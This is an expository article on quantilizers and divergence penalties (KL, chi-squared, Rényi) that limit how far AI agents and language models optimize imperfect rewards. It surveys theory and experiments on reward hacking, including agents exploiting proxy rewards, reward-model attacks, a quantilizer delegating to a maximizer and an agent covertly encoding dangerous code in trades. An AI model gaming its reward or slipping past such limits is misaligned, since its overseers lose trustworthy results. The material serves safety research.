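A high enough score can outweigh any entropy bonus. If the faulty action in the last example had a false score of 5,000 instead of 50, the agent would take it almost every time, even at a temperature of 21.7. A quantilizer limits the probability of each action directly. It uses the scores only to rank the actions, so once the faulty action ranks first, a higher false score doesn't make it more likely.

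Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed quantilizers in 2015 for agents whose stated utility omits some of the harm their actions could cause. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system that trades shares for profit without regard for whether it crashes the market.

### Drawing from the top of a base distribution

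The designer starts with a trusted base distribution γ over acts, such as the probability that a human would choose each act. The agent ranks the acts by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under γ add up to q. If the last act would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits is counted. The agent then draws one of these acts at random, in proportion to the counted probabilities. With q = 1 the agent samples from γ, and as q approaches zero it always takes the best act that has any probability under γ.

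Suppose people who face the three-plan problem choose the cautious plan 50% of the time, the middle plan 40% and the bold plan 10%. At p = 0.1, the bold plan ranks first and the middle plan second. With q = 0.25, the agent keeps the bold plan's full probability of 0.1 and takes the remaining 0.15 from the middle plan. Dividing by 0.25 gives the bold plan a probability of 0.4 and the middle plan 0.6.

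### The best policy under a bound on unknown costs

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of act a, which can be any non-negative number. Taylor considered policies π that satisfy

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a) for every such cost function c.

The expected cost of such a policy is at most 1/q times that of the base, whatever the hidden costs are. Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all policies that satisfy this condition.

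The proof shows that the condition on all cost functions is equivalent to requiring π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every act, where γ(a) is the act's base probability. If a policy exceeds this cap for some act, it breaks the bound for the cost function that is 1 on that act and 0 on all others. Conversely, if a policy satisfies every cap, multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all acts gives the bound. The q-quantilizer maximizes expected utility under these caps because it gives the best act as much probability as its cap allows, then the second best, and so on until no probability is left.

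An act with zero base probability has a cap of zero, so the agent can never use a strategy that lies entirely outside the base, however good it looks.

### The same rule as a game

Taylor's bound does not determine q. To choose q, we can let Nature pick any hidden costs whose expected value under the base distribution is at most k. The agent maximizes its expected utility minus its expected hidden cost.

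For a given policy, we can write each term π(a) c(a) as the ratio π(a)/γ(a) times γ(a) c(a). The second factors add up to at most k, so the expected cost is at most

k × the largest value of π(a)/γ(a).

Nature reaches this limit by putting its whole budget on the act with the largest ratio. If we fix the largest ratio at 1/q, the worst cost is k/q, so the agent can only improve its expected utility. Taylor showed that the q-quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this constraint. The agent's best policy against Nature is therefore the quantilizer whose q maximizes expected utility minus k/q.

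We can also solve the game from Nature's side. Nature chooses a level v such that

Σ γ(a) max(U(a) − v, 0) = k,

where U(a) is the stated expected utility of act a, and sets each act's cost to max(U(a) − v, 0). Every act that looked better than v is now worth exactly v, and the rest were worth no more than v to begin with. No policy can earn more than v against these costs. Now let q be the total base probability of the acts that looked better than v. The stated utility of these acts exceeds v by k/q on average, so the q-quantilizer earns v even after the worst possible cost of k/q. Neither side can improve on this, so the two choices form a saddle point.

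Grünwald and Dawid's theorem covers this game if we let the state be the one act x that carries the entire hidden cost, k/γ(x). If Nature gives state x probability ν(x), the expected cost of act a is kν(a)/γ(a). Every cost function that uses the full budget corresponds to one distribution ν. Γ contains every distribution over the acts, so it is convex and closed, and the losses are bounded if there are finitely many acts and each has a positive base probability. The generalized entropy of ν is the smallest value of kν(a)/γ(a) − U(a) over all acts. Its maximum is −v, which Nature reaches by reducing the best acts to the same net utility, and the quantilizer is the robust Bayes act.

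As with the coin of unknown bias, the entropy maximum does not determine how the agent should randomize. All the levelled acts are equally good against Nature's choice, but if the agent always took one of them, Nature could move the whole cost to that act. Γ is as wide as possible because the agent claims no knowledge of which act carries the cost. The base and the budget k keep the rule from being as pessimistic as Wald's.

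The solution is the same if hidden effects can also be benefits and the average absolute error of the stated utility under the base is at most k, because using part of the allowed error for benefits does not make the worst case worse. If the agent can also do nothing, which has a value of zero, it should act only if v is positive.

### The three plans with a hidden cost

The table shows four quantilizers for the three-plan example. The last column is the expected loss plus the worst hidden cost when the budget k is 0.5.

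| q | Cautious | Middle | Bold | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss if the model is wrong | Worst total loss at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.12 | 6 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.24 | 8 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.18 | 11 | 4.18 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 20 | 7.00 |

With this budget the best q is 0.5. Nature adds a loss of 1.24 to the bold plan and 0.94 to the middle plan, which brings both to a total loss of 3.24. The best q is still 0.5 for any k between 0.03 and 0.88. Below that range the agent should always take the bold plan, and above it the agent should imitate the base. A q of 0.25 is optimal only if k is exactly 0.03, when every q from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the same guarantee. With many acts instead of three, the best q would change more gradually.

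If the world model is wrong, the agent with q = 0.25 loses 11 on average, compared with 6 for the base. This is within Taylor's bound of four times the base's loss, but an agent that always took the middle plan would lose only 5. The quantilizer still ranks the plans by their expected losses at p = 0.1, so it shifts probability towards the bold plan, which has the largest loss if that estimate is wrong.

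The agent could try to allow for an error in p by enlarging k. If p is really 0.4, the expected loss is higher than the agent thinks by 0.9 for the middle plan and by 6 for the bold plan. The average increase under the base is 0.96. With a budget of 0.96, the agent imitates the base and has an expected loss of 4.08 at p = 0.4, compared with 3.2 for the middle plan. The quantilizer does worse because it guards against a hidden loss on any plan, whereas a higher p mostly raises the loss of the bold one.

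To guard against both problems, an agent can rank the plans by their worst expected loss over a set of distributions, as in distributionally robust optimization, and then quantilize. If p may be as high as 0.4, the middle plan ranks first. Its base probability of 0.4 exceeds q = 0.25, so the agent always takes it.

### How far an agent can safely optimize

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses quantilizers as a response to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what we want once we optimize it. In the extreme version, the measure works well for typical acts but fails for the unusual acts that score highest. The paper compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random draw is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any of the apples. If the measure overestimates utility by c on average over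 the base distribution, and the designer accepts an average overestimate of r, then q should be c/r.

In *Robustness as a path to AI alignment*, Demski describes the general idea as protection against an adversary with limited power to deceive the agent about its true utility. The adversary may make one terrible act look excellent or make many good acts look slightly worse. Demski contrasts this with a Bayesian agent that assigns probabilities to possible utility functions. If those probabilities are wrong, the Bayesian agent can over-optimize just as badly and has no guarantee. One reader objected that describing the right adversaries may be no easier than describing the right utility functions. However, the quantilizer needs less information, because its designer must state only the average hidden cost under the base, not which acts carry it.

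But even this one number is hard to obtain when the harm is a rare catastrophe. If c is the probability of catastrophe under the base, the quantilizer's risk is at most c/q. With q = 0.01, this bound guarantees a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 only if c is at most 1 in 100,000. Establishing that by sampling, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 draws from the base without a catastrophe.

A designer may not be able to tell from the agent's results that q is too small. Suppose the scores of the base's acts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every act that scores above 0.999 is a catastrophe. With q = 0.1, the average score is 0.95 and the risk is 1%. Lowering q to 0.01 raises the score to 0.995 and the risk to 10%. At q = 0.001, the score is 0.9995 and catastrophe is certain. Demski and Garrabrant call quantilization risky because a designer can keep improving performance by lowering q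 until the agent suddenly fails. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilization to reinforcement learning, leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

If the designer knew where the catastrophes began, the agent could take an act that scores just below 0.999. More generally, someone who knows how the errors in the score are distributed can calculate the best percentile and needs no randomness. However, a small mistake about that distribution can greatly change the calculated percentile.

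The bound is useless if catastrophes are more common in the base than the acts the agent needs. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski considers drawing whole AI systems from a base distribution. Among random systems, capable ones with the intended values may be far rarer than capable ones with other values. The agent would then need a q smaller than c, so c/q would exceed 1. As one remedy, Demski suggests drawing small modifications of a system people already trust, so that the base contains fewer dangerous systems.

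Repeating the process with each output distribution as the next base can also compound the risk. Three rounds with q = 0.1 can multiply the original risk by 1,000. Demski's proposed scheme has many such rounds, so each round would have to improve the detection of catastrophes enough to make up for the extra optimization. He doubts that quantilizers are the right starting point for the scheme.

### When the base also does unseen good

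Taylor's guarantee assumes that the stated utility omits costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens if it also omits benefits. Carey requires only that the hidden effects average at least −k under the base, so hidden benefits in some acts can make up for hidden costs in others. If no act has a hidden benefit above b, a q-quantilizer's true expected utility is at least its stated expected utility minus

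k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

For example, take k = 1 and q = 0.1. Without hidden benefits, the agent can lose at most 10 through hidden costs. If hidden benefits of up to 2 are possible, it can lose 28. This happens when the 90% of acts that the agent discards each have a hidden benefit of 2 and the remaining 10% each have a hidden cost of 28, which still gives an average of −1 under the base.

Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unbounded but no hidden cost can exceed a known amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base or maximizing the stated utility. A quantilizer between these extremes has a weaker guarantee, because the hidden benefits may all lie in the acts it discards.

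Ordinary human acts may have large effects, both good and bad. A remark that delays someone by a minute can change who they meet. If half of all acts do 100 units of unforeseen good and half do 100 units of harm, the effects of imitation average to zero, but a quantilizer might draw only harmful acts. MIRI lists such cases among the known weaknesses of the method. If people notice that an agent is giving up a benefit they value, they can switch the agent off and add the benefit to its utility function, but they can't do this for benefits nobody knows about.

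### Where the base distribution comes from

Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for the base, but a good enough model of one person may predict a single act with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from. A designer could vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the person sees the options, and use the range of choices the model predicts. But some variations lead to worse choices. For example, changing the temperature of the room changes whether people put on a jacket, and some of the resulting choices are worse than others. Another suggestion is to ignore human behaviour and give a higher base probability to acts with less impact on the world.

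A language model trained on human text can also serve as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns against asking such a model to imitate very capable agents, because its outputs would then be riskier than normal human actions and more likely to resemble those of a deceptive agent. The quantilizer's bound still holds relative to this new base, but the base is less trustworthy.

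A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to get a high score. MIRI replies that this is unlikely if such delegation is very rare under the base distribution. But quantilizing can multiply the probability of delegation by up to 1/q. If that probability is one in 10,000 under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may delegate in up to one case in 10. Demski adds that delegation could become ordinary in a world full of highly intelligent quantilizers, where the tools for building a maximizer would be readily available. A quantilizer also has no special reason to build quantilizers rather than other kinds of agents.

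### Repeated choices

Taylor showed that the bound can weaken quickly over a sequence of decisions. Suppose an agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and earns that amount. The base is uniform and q is 1/8. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. The base does this with probability 1/64, so if the hidden cost occurs only for such pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the base's. An agent that quantilizes pairs of numbers draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Its expected cost is at most 8 times the base's, and it earns 1.667 on average over the two games, compared with 1.875 for the agent that quantilizes each game separately.

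With 100 separate decisions and q = 0.5 for each, the factor is 2 to the power 100, or about 10³⁰. To keep it at 1,000, the agent would need a q of about 0.93 for each decision, which is close to imitation. The factor stays at 1/q if the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each decision, but Taylor gives an example where relying on this assumption would be disastrous. An AI system buys or sells one share every minute, and the base does each with probability 1/2. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones and, after a million minutes, runs them as a program. No single choice is more than twice as likely as under the base, yet the system could use its choices to write the code of a dangerous AI.

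The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans. With q equal to one in a million, it would choose from the best millionth of the plans a human might follow. It could be certain to cause a disaster only if the human had at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. This is hard to compute because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy found a version that is easier to compute. In Kosoy's model the environment is a Markov decision process, and the hidden cost is a sum of unknown penalties for the states the agent visits. The agent compares how often it visits each state with how often the base policy does, counting later visits less. It then maximizes

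expected reward − k × the largest ratio of its visits to the base policy's visits.

Suppose the base policy steps left or right with equal probability, and reaching a certain state takes ten consecutive steps to the right. A policy that always steps right at most doubles the base policy's probability of any single step, but it reaches that state 1,024 times as often. Kosoy's criterion penalizes it for the full ratio.

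If the agent discounts later rewards by a constant factor per step, its best policy depends only on the current state, though the policy may have to be random, unlike in ordinary planning. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* proves that an algorithm can find an exact best policy in polynomial time, so cautious planning is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning here. The method requires a known environment and penalties that each depend on a single state. In the share-trading example, the state would have to include the whole record of trades, so the number of states would be astronomical.

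### Performance at safe settings

One objection to quantilizing is that it gains little from each extra unit of risk. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the share of actions the agent keeps. Ten bits means choosing from the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution, which multiplies the bound on cost by 1,024. On this view, developers would usually get more by training a larger model for longer. Defenders answer that quantilizers were meant as an alternative to maximizers, for tasks where the base distribution already succeeds fairly often, and not as a way to make an imitator safer.

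Another critic argues that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect maximizer limited to about n bits of output, and that such limits were already considered inadequate for safety. The critic assumes the base is something like a random choice among all possible computer programs. The argument is weaker for a base of human acts, in which dangerous programs may be much rarer.

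Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differs from the true one. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human demonstrations with the highest stated reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Staying up and moving forward |
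| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the stated reward exploited it. The car stayed on the hill to the right instead of going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers had higher true rewards than these agents, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation.

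The theory does not predict this pattern. Only Video Pinball satisfies the condition that hidden effects are never beneficial, yet quantilizing didn't help there. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the best 1% of the pinball demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 on Hopper. A learned imitation can also differ from the distribution it is meant to copy, and Taylor's bound does not cover those errors.

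A simpler method draws N acts from the base and takes the one with the highest score. This makes no act more than N times as likely as it is under the base, so the bound on hidden costs is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this method for language models and assumes, as Taylor does, that a learned score is reliable only for typical outputs of the base.

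### Agents that aim for a target

A quantilizer still prefers acts with higher scores. Aspiration-based agents instead try to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. They differ from satisficers, which accept any result above a threshold and so may still maximize.

Such an agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from each state. If the target lies between them, the agent picks one action to aim for a total at or below the target and one to aim for a total at or above it, then randomizes between them so that the average equals the target. After each step it adjusts the target to the new state. If its world model is correct, the expected total always equals the original target.

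Suppose an agent wants four apples on average, and the market sells them in packs of three. It can walk there and buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs otherwise. It can instead take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, and buy two packs if it does. Because many policies meet the target, the designer can add other criteria, such as low variability or little change to the environment, and the agent can still meet the target in full.

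These criteria have to provide most of the safety. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial average global temperature could meet its target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the three-plan example, a target of 2.3 for the expected loss at p = 0.1 allows the agent either to take the middle plan every time or to take the bold plan 85% of the time and the cautious plan otherwise. If the model is wrong, the first policy loses 5 and the second loses 17.6 on average.

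## Keeping a language model close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models face much the same problem as the designer of a quantilizer. They have a score that they can't fully trust and a model whose ordinary behaviour they mostly can. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The developers then train the language model to earn higher scores. If they maximized the score alone, the model might learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so the usual objective includes a KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

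expected score − β KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is a reference policy (often the same model before this stage of training), and β is the penalty per nat of divergence. Developers usually add the score at the end of a response and spread the penalty over its tokens (words or parts of words).

According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced this penalty for sequence models in 2017 to preserve what a model had learned from data. It remains a key part of RLHF, and it also limits over-optimization. Leo Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in 2023 and found that as a model moves away from π₀, its true quality first rises and then falls.

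As in Ortega and Lee's game, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(score/β). Suppose π₀ gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it 13.8β above all the others, which have equal scores. The trained model then produces the harmful response half the time. The adversary implied by the penalty can lower that response's score by at most 13.8β, so the minimax guarantee does not cover larger errors. The exponential form also never reduces a bad response's probability to zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that once training with a KL penalty is near its optimum, making bad outputs rarer must lower average return.

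### One harmful act under three limits

Developers can also set a fixed limit on a policy's distance from π₀, but how well this limits harmful acts depends on how distance is measured. Suppose again that π₀ gives a harmful act a probability of one in a million. A policy whose KL divergence from π₀ is at most 1 nat can raise this probability to 9.5%. A quantilizer with q = 1/e, which makes no act more than e times as likely as under π₀, can raise it only to 2.7 in a million.

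The chi-squared divergence lies between these two. It is the average under π₀ of the squared relative change in probability:

χ²(π, π₀) = Σ π₀(x) [π(x)/π₀(x) − 1]².

With a chi-squared limit of 1.72, the harmful act can reach 0.13%.

All three limits are equally large on a scale named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π, π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ π(x) [π(x)/π₀(x)]^(α−1).

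The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The three limits therefore all set a Rényi divergence of 1, at different orders. Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2016) proposed using the whole family as penalties in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*. Order 1 gives the exponential policy above, infinite order gives a quantilizer, and the orders in between give compromises between the two.

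The table shows the largest probability that the harmful act can reach, in chances per million.

| Rényi order | Limit | If π₀ gives it one in a million | If π₀ gives it one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KL divergence of 1 nat | 95,000 | 59,000 |
| 2 | Chi-squared divergence of 1.72 | 1,300 | 41 |
| 4 | Rényi divergence of 1 | 66 | 0.37 |
| Infinite | Probability ratio of e | 2.7 | 0.0027 |

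The KL limit is so loose because it uses only the logarithm of the probability ratio. Going from one in a million to 9.5% multiplies the probability by 95,000, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and the KL divergence weights this by the 9.5% chance that the policy takes the act. Making the reference policy a thousand times safer therefore hardly helps under the KL limit, whereas under the ratio limit it makes the trained policy a thousand times safer too.

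The choice of distance matters much less for common acts. In the three-plan example, suppose π₀ is the base from the previous section, which chooses the bold plan 10% of the time. The policy with the lowest expected loss at p = 0.1 then chooses the bold plan 27% of the time under the ratio limit, 44% under the chi-squared limit and 56% under the KL limit.

The table applies equally to rare acts that are good. In Taylor's example, an AI system can solve Sudoku puzzles but not the way a person does, so its imitation of a person almost never fills in a grid correctly. If the imitation succeeds one time in a million, a policy under the ratio limit succeeds at most 2.7 times in a million. A policy under the KL limit can succeed 9.5% of the time, but not necessarily by solving the puzzle in a humanlike way. When the reference policy seldom does what the developers want, a policy under a strict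 limit will seldom do it either.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

The limits also differ in what a designer must know to bound the harm. Let c(x) be the hidden cost of response x. Under the ratio limit, the expected cost is at most e times its average under π₀. Under the chi-squared limit, it is at most √(e · E[c²]), where the expectation is under π₀. Under the KL limit, the bound is the dual from distributionally robust optimization, with π₀ as the reference distribution. This bound requires the average of exp(c/λ) under π₀ to be finite for some λ > 0. For heavy-tailed costs, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, that average is infinite for every λ > 0, so the KL limit gives no bound.

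Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can exploit this gap. If the score is heavy-tailed under π₀, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from π₀. Suppose the score exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives a response scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 gains about 10 or more on average, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives a response scoring above a million one time in 100,000 gains at least as much, at only 0.0003 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so a chi-squared limit would rule out both. If the extreme scores are errors, the true quality barely changes, because nearly all responses are unchanged.

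Kwa and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, then the true utility grows without limit as the developers reduce β. The independence assumption is strong, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it.

They then checked the tails of two reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Random strings of tokens gave similar results for the smaller model and ambiguous ones for the larger. A search for adversarial inputs found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. These reward models, as tested in 2024, therefore did not clearly present the danger described by the theorem.

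In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) artificially gave a small reward model's scores heavy tails. They raised the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which left the ranking of responses unchanged. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on these scores and used a stronger reward model only to judge the results. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, those scores rose and levelled off.

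In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacking model to send strings of tokens directly to a reward model, without the prompt. Such attacks can earn high scores for nonsense. With the KL penalty, scores from an independent reward model again rose and then fell, while at orders 2 and 4 they approached a plateau. These results make the 2024 tests less reassuring, although the attacker had unusually direct access to the reward model.

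These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from the kind of penalty rather than its strength. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were at least as strong as the KL penalty for the same policy. A KL penalty with a larger β might have avoided some of the collapse.

### Chi-squared limits and correlated rewards

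With a chi-squared penalty, developers can turn a modest assumption about the score into a guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the available reward, the proxy, has a correlation of r with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two can differ by any amount. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations under the base. The true gain, measured in the same way, is then at least

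(1/r) [g − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

If r = 0.8, g = 1.2 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.72, the true reward rises by at least 0.52 standard deviations. If g falls below 0.79 at the same divergence, this lower bound is negative, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed. The policy must also avoid any state or action that has zero probability under the base policy.

This divergence compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, as Kosoy's criterion did in the previous section. The usual RLHF penalty compares only the actions. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response, but in longer tasks small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually leads to very different glucose levels.

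Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in five environments, with five runs for each setting. In the RLHF environment, they used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between those last two scores is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. In the diabetes simulation, the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing visits to states and actions mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Penalties on actions did not improve on the base policy's true reward of about −73,000. Penalties on visits to states and actions raised it to −48,900 with KL and −47,600 with chi-squared.

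Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the minimax rule directly. Nature chooses any true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and the policy maximizes its reward in the worst case. The worst-case gain is

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

In the example above, this guarantees a gain of 0.64 standard deviations instead of 0.52. The penalty vanishes if the policy changes each act's probability, relative to the base, in proportion to how far that act's proxy reward is from the average, because any part of the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy then cancels out. A chi-squared penalty alone does not account for this.

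In tests by Liu and colleagues, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from Laidlaw's method, and their true rewards remained competitive. The new method maximizes the worst-case reward, so the improvement in that measure mainly shows that the optimization works. A low assumed correlation can still make the policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried limiting Nature's choice of reward to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and commuting time. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features they had left out.

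### Best-of-N sampling with pessimism

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use the score to choose among its responses. Best-of-N sampling, which the previous section described as a simpler alternative to a quantilizer, makes no response more than N times as likely as it is under π₀. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that this limit gives weak protection against errors in the score when N is large. The paper's bound on the loss from these errors grows with √N × ε, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the score under π₀. With N = 8,192 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.9, so the bound guarantees almost nothing if a perfect response is worth 1.

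N has two conflicting roles here. A larger N makes it more likely that the sample contains a good response, but also that it contains a bad response with a mistakenly high score. Huang and colleagues separate these roles with a method they call inference-time pessimism. They aim for the policy that is best under a chi-squared penalty, which gives each response the probability

π₀(x) × max(0, score − λ)/β,

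where λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates λ from N samples, then goes through the samples and accepts each one with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. A larger N makes this more accurate but no bolder. Under this policy, the harmful response that scored 13.8β above the rest would have a probability of about 15 in a million instead of one half.

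Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, this method achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, and that in some cases best-of-N cannot do so for any N. They compared the two methods at N = 8,192 on three sets of questions. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini alone, with the smallest and the largest of four reward models.

| Questions | Smallest, best-of-N | Smallest, pessimism | Largest, best-of-N | Largest, pessimism |
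|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −5.6 | −0.7 | +16.2 | +21.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Best-of-N did better in four of the 12 combinations of questions and reward models, but never by more than 0.93, so caution did little harm here. It helped most on MMLU with the second-smallest reward model, where accuracy rose by 14.3%, compared with 7.6% for best-of-N. However, many of the differences are within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues report the results for the best β, so a developer who chose β badly could lose more. They suggest that the methods were often close because every answer is simply right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability evenly over the right answers, and under their theory best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal.

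### Rewards from automatic checks

Heavy tails are not a problem when the reward can only be 0 or 1. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier checks the response, for example by running the model's code on tests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the dominant algorithm includes a KL penalty, but that some researchers drop it because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *A Comedy of Estimators* adds that they also want freer exploration and lower memory use.

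A model can also exploit a bounded reward, and may need to change its behaviour only slightly to do so. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without known answers, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. It can earn this reward by always giving the same final answer. A penalty on each token then penalises only the change to the few answer tokens, since the reasoning can stay the same. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward was the model's own certainty, and a KL penalty delayed the collapse of the model's responses but did not prevent it.

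Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. Suppose two responses both pass the verifier, but only one is correct. The training record is the same whichever one is correct. An update that makes the first response rarer and the second more common reduces errors if the first is wrong, but increases them if the first is correct. So no method that uses only the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct responses. This includes every penalty for leaving π₀, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

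The proposed remedy is to audit some accepted responses and use their true labels to correct the direction of training. In a test on a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this trend. Minimax reasoning can use a known limit on reward errors, but someone has to check some responses to find where the errors are.

### When the trusted policy is a prediction of a person

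The discussion so far has assumed that the reference policy is trustworthy. In practice, the reference is a language model, which only predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit can then fail even if those people would never do anything harmful. Suppose a person never takes a certain act, but a model of that person gives it a one-in-a-million chance because it cannot rule the act out. The model is an excellent prediction by the usual measure, since the KL divergence of the person from the model is about one millionth of a nat. But a policy that copies the model exactly has an infinite KL divergence from the person, and a policy with a KL limit of 1 nat from the model can take the act up to 9.5% of the time.

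Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

- For each hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
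- The second hypothesis needs a slightly longer program, so it starts with a somewhat lower weight.
- If E has never happened, the two hypotheses have made identical predictions, and no amount of past data can separate them.
- When E happens, the agent can adopt the behaviour that the second hypothesis predicts, at a KL cost that depends only on the extra program length.

If the extra program takes 20 bits, its relative weight is about one in a million, and switching adds about 14 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the agent then continues. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The conclusion matters if policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for very capable agents with an imperfect reward.

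An experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model that served as both the reference policy and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned a reward when another program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. In each 256-token episode, the agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats.

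With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies, and the student then did the same. The agent used most of the budget at the start, because once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the agent was less reliably silent. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes without raising the budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

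The experiment shows that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still adopt a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not confirm the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were too weak to test the link between reward and simplicity. They also left out one of the four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward.

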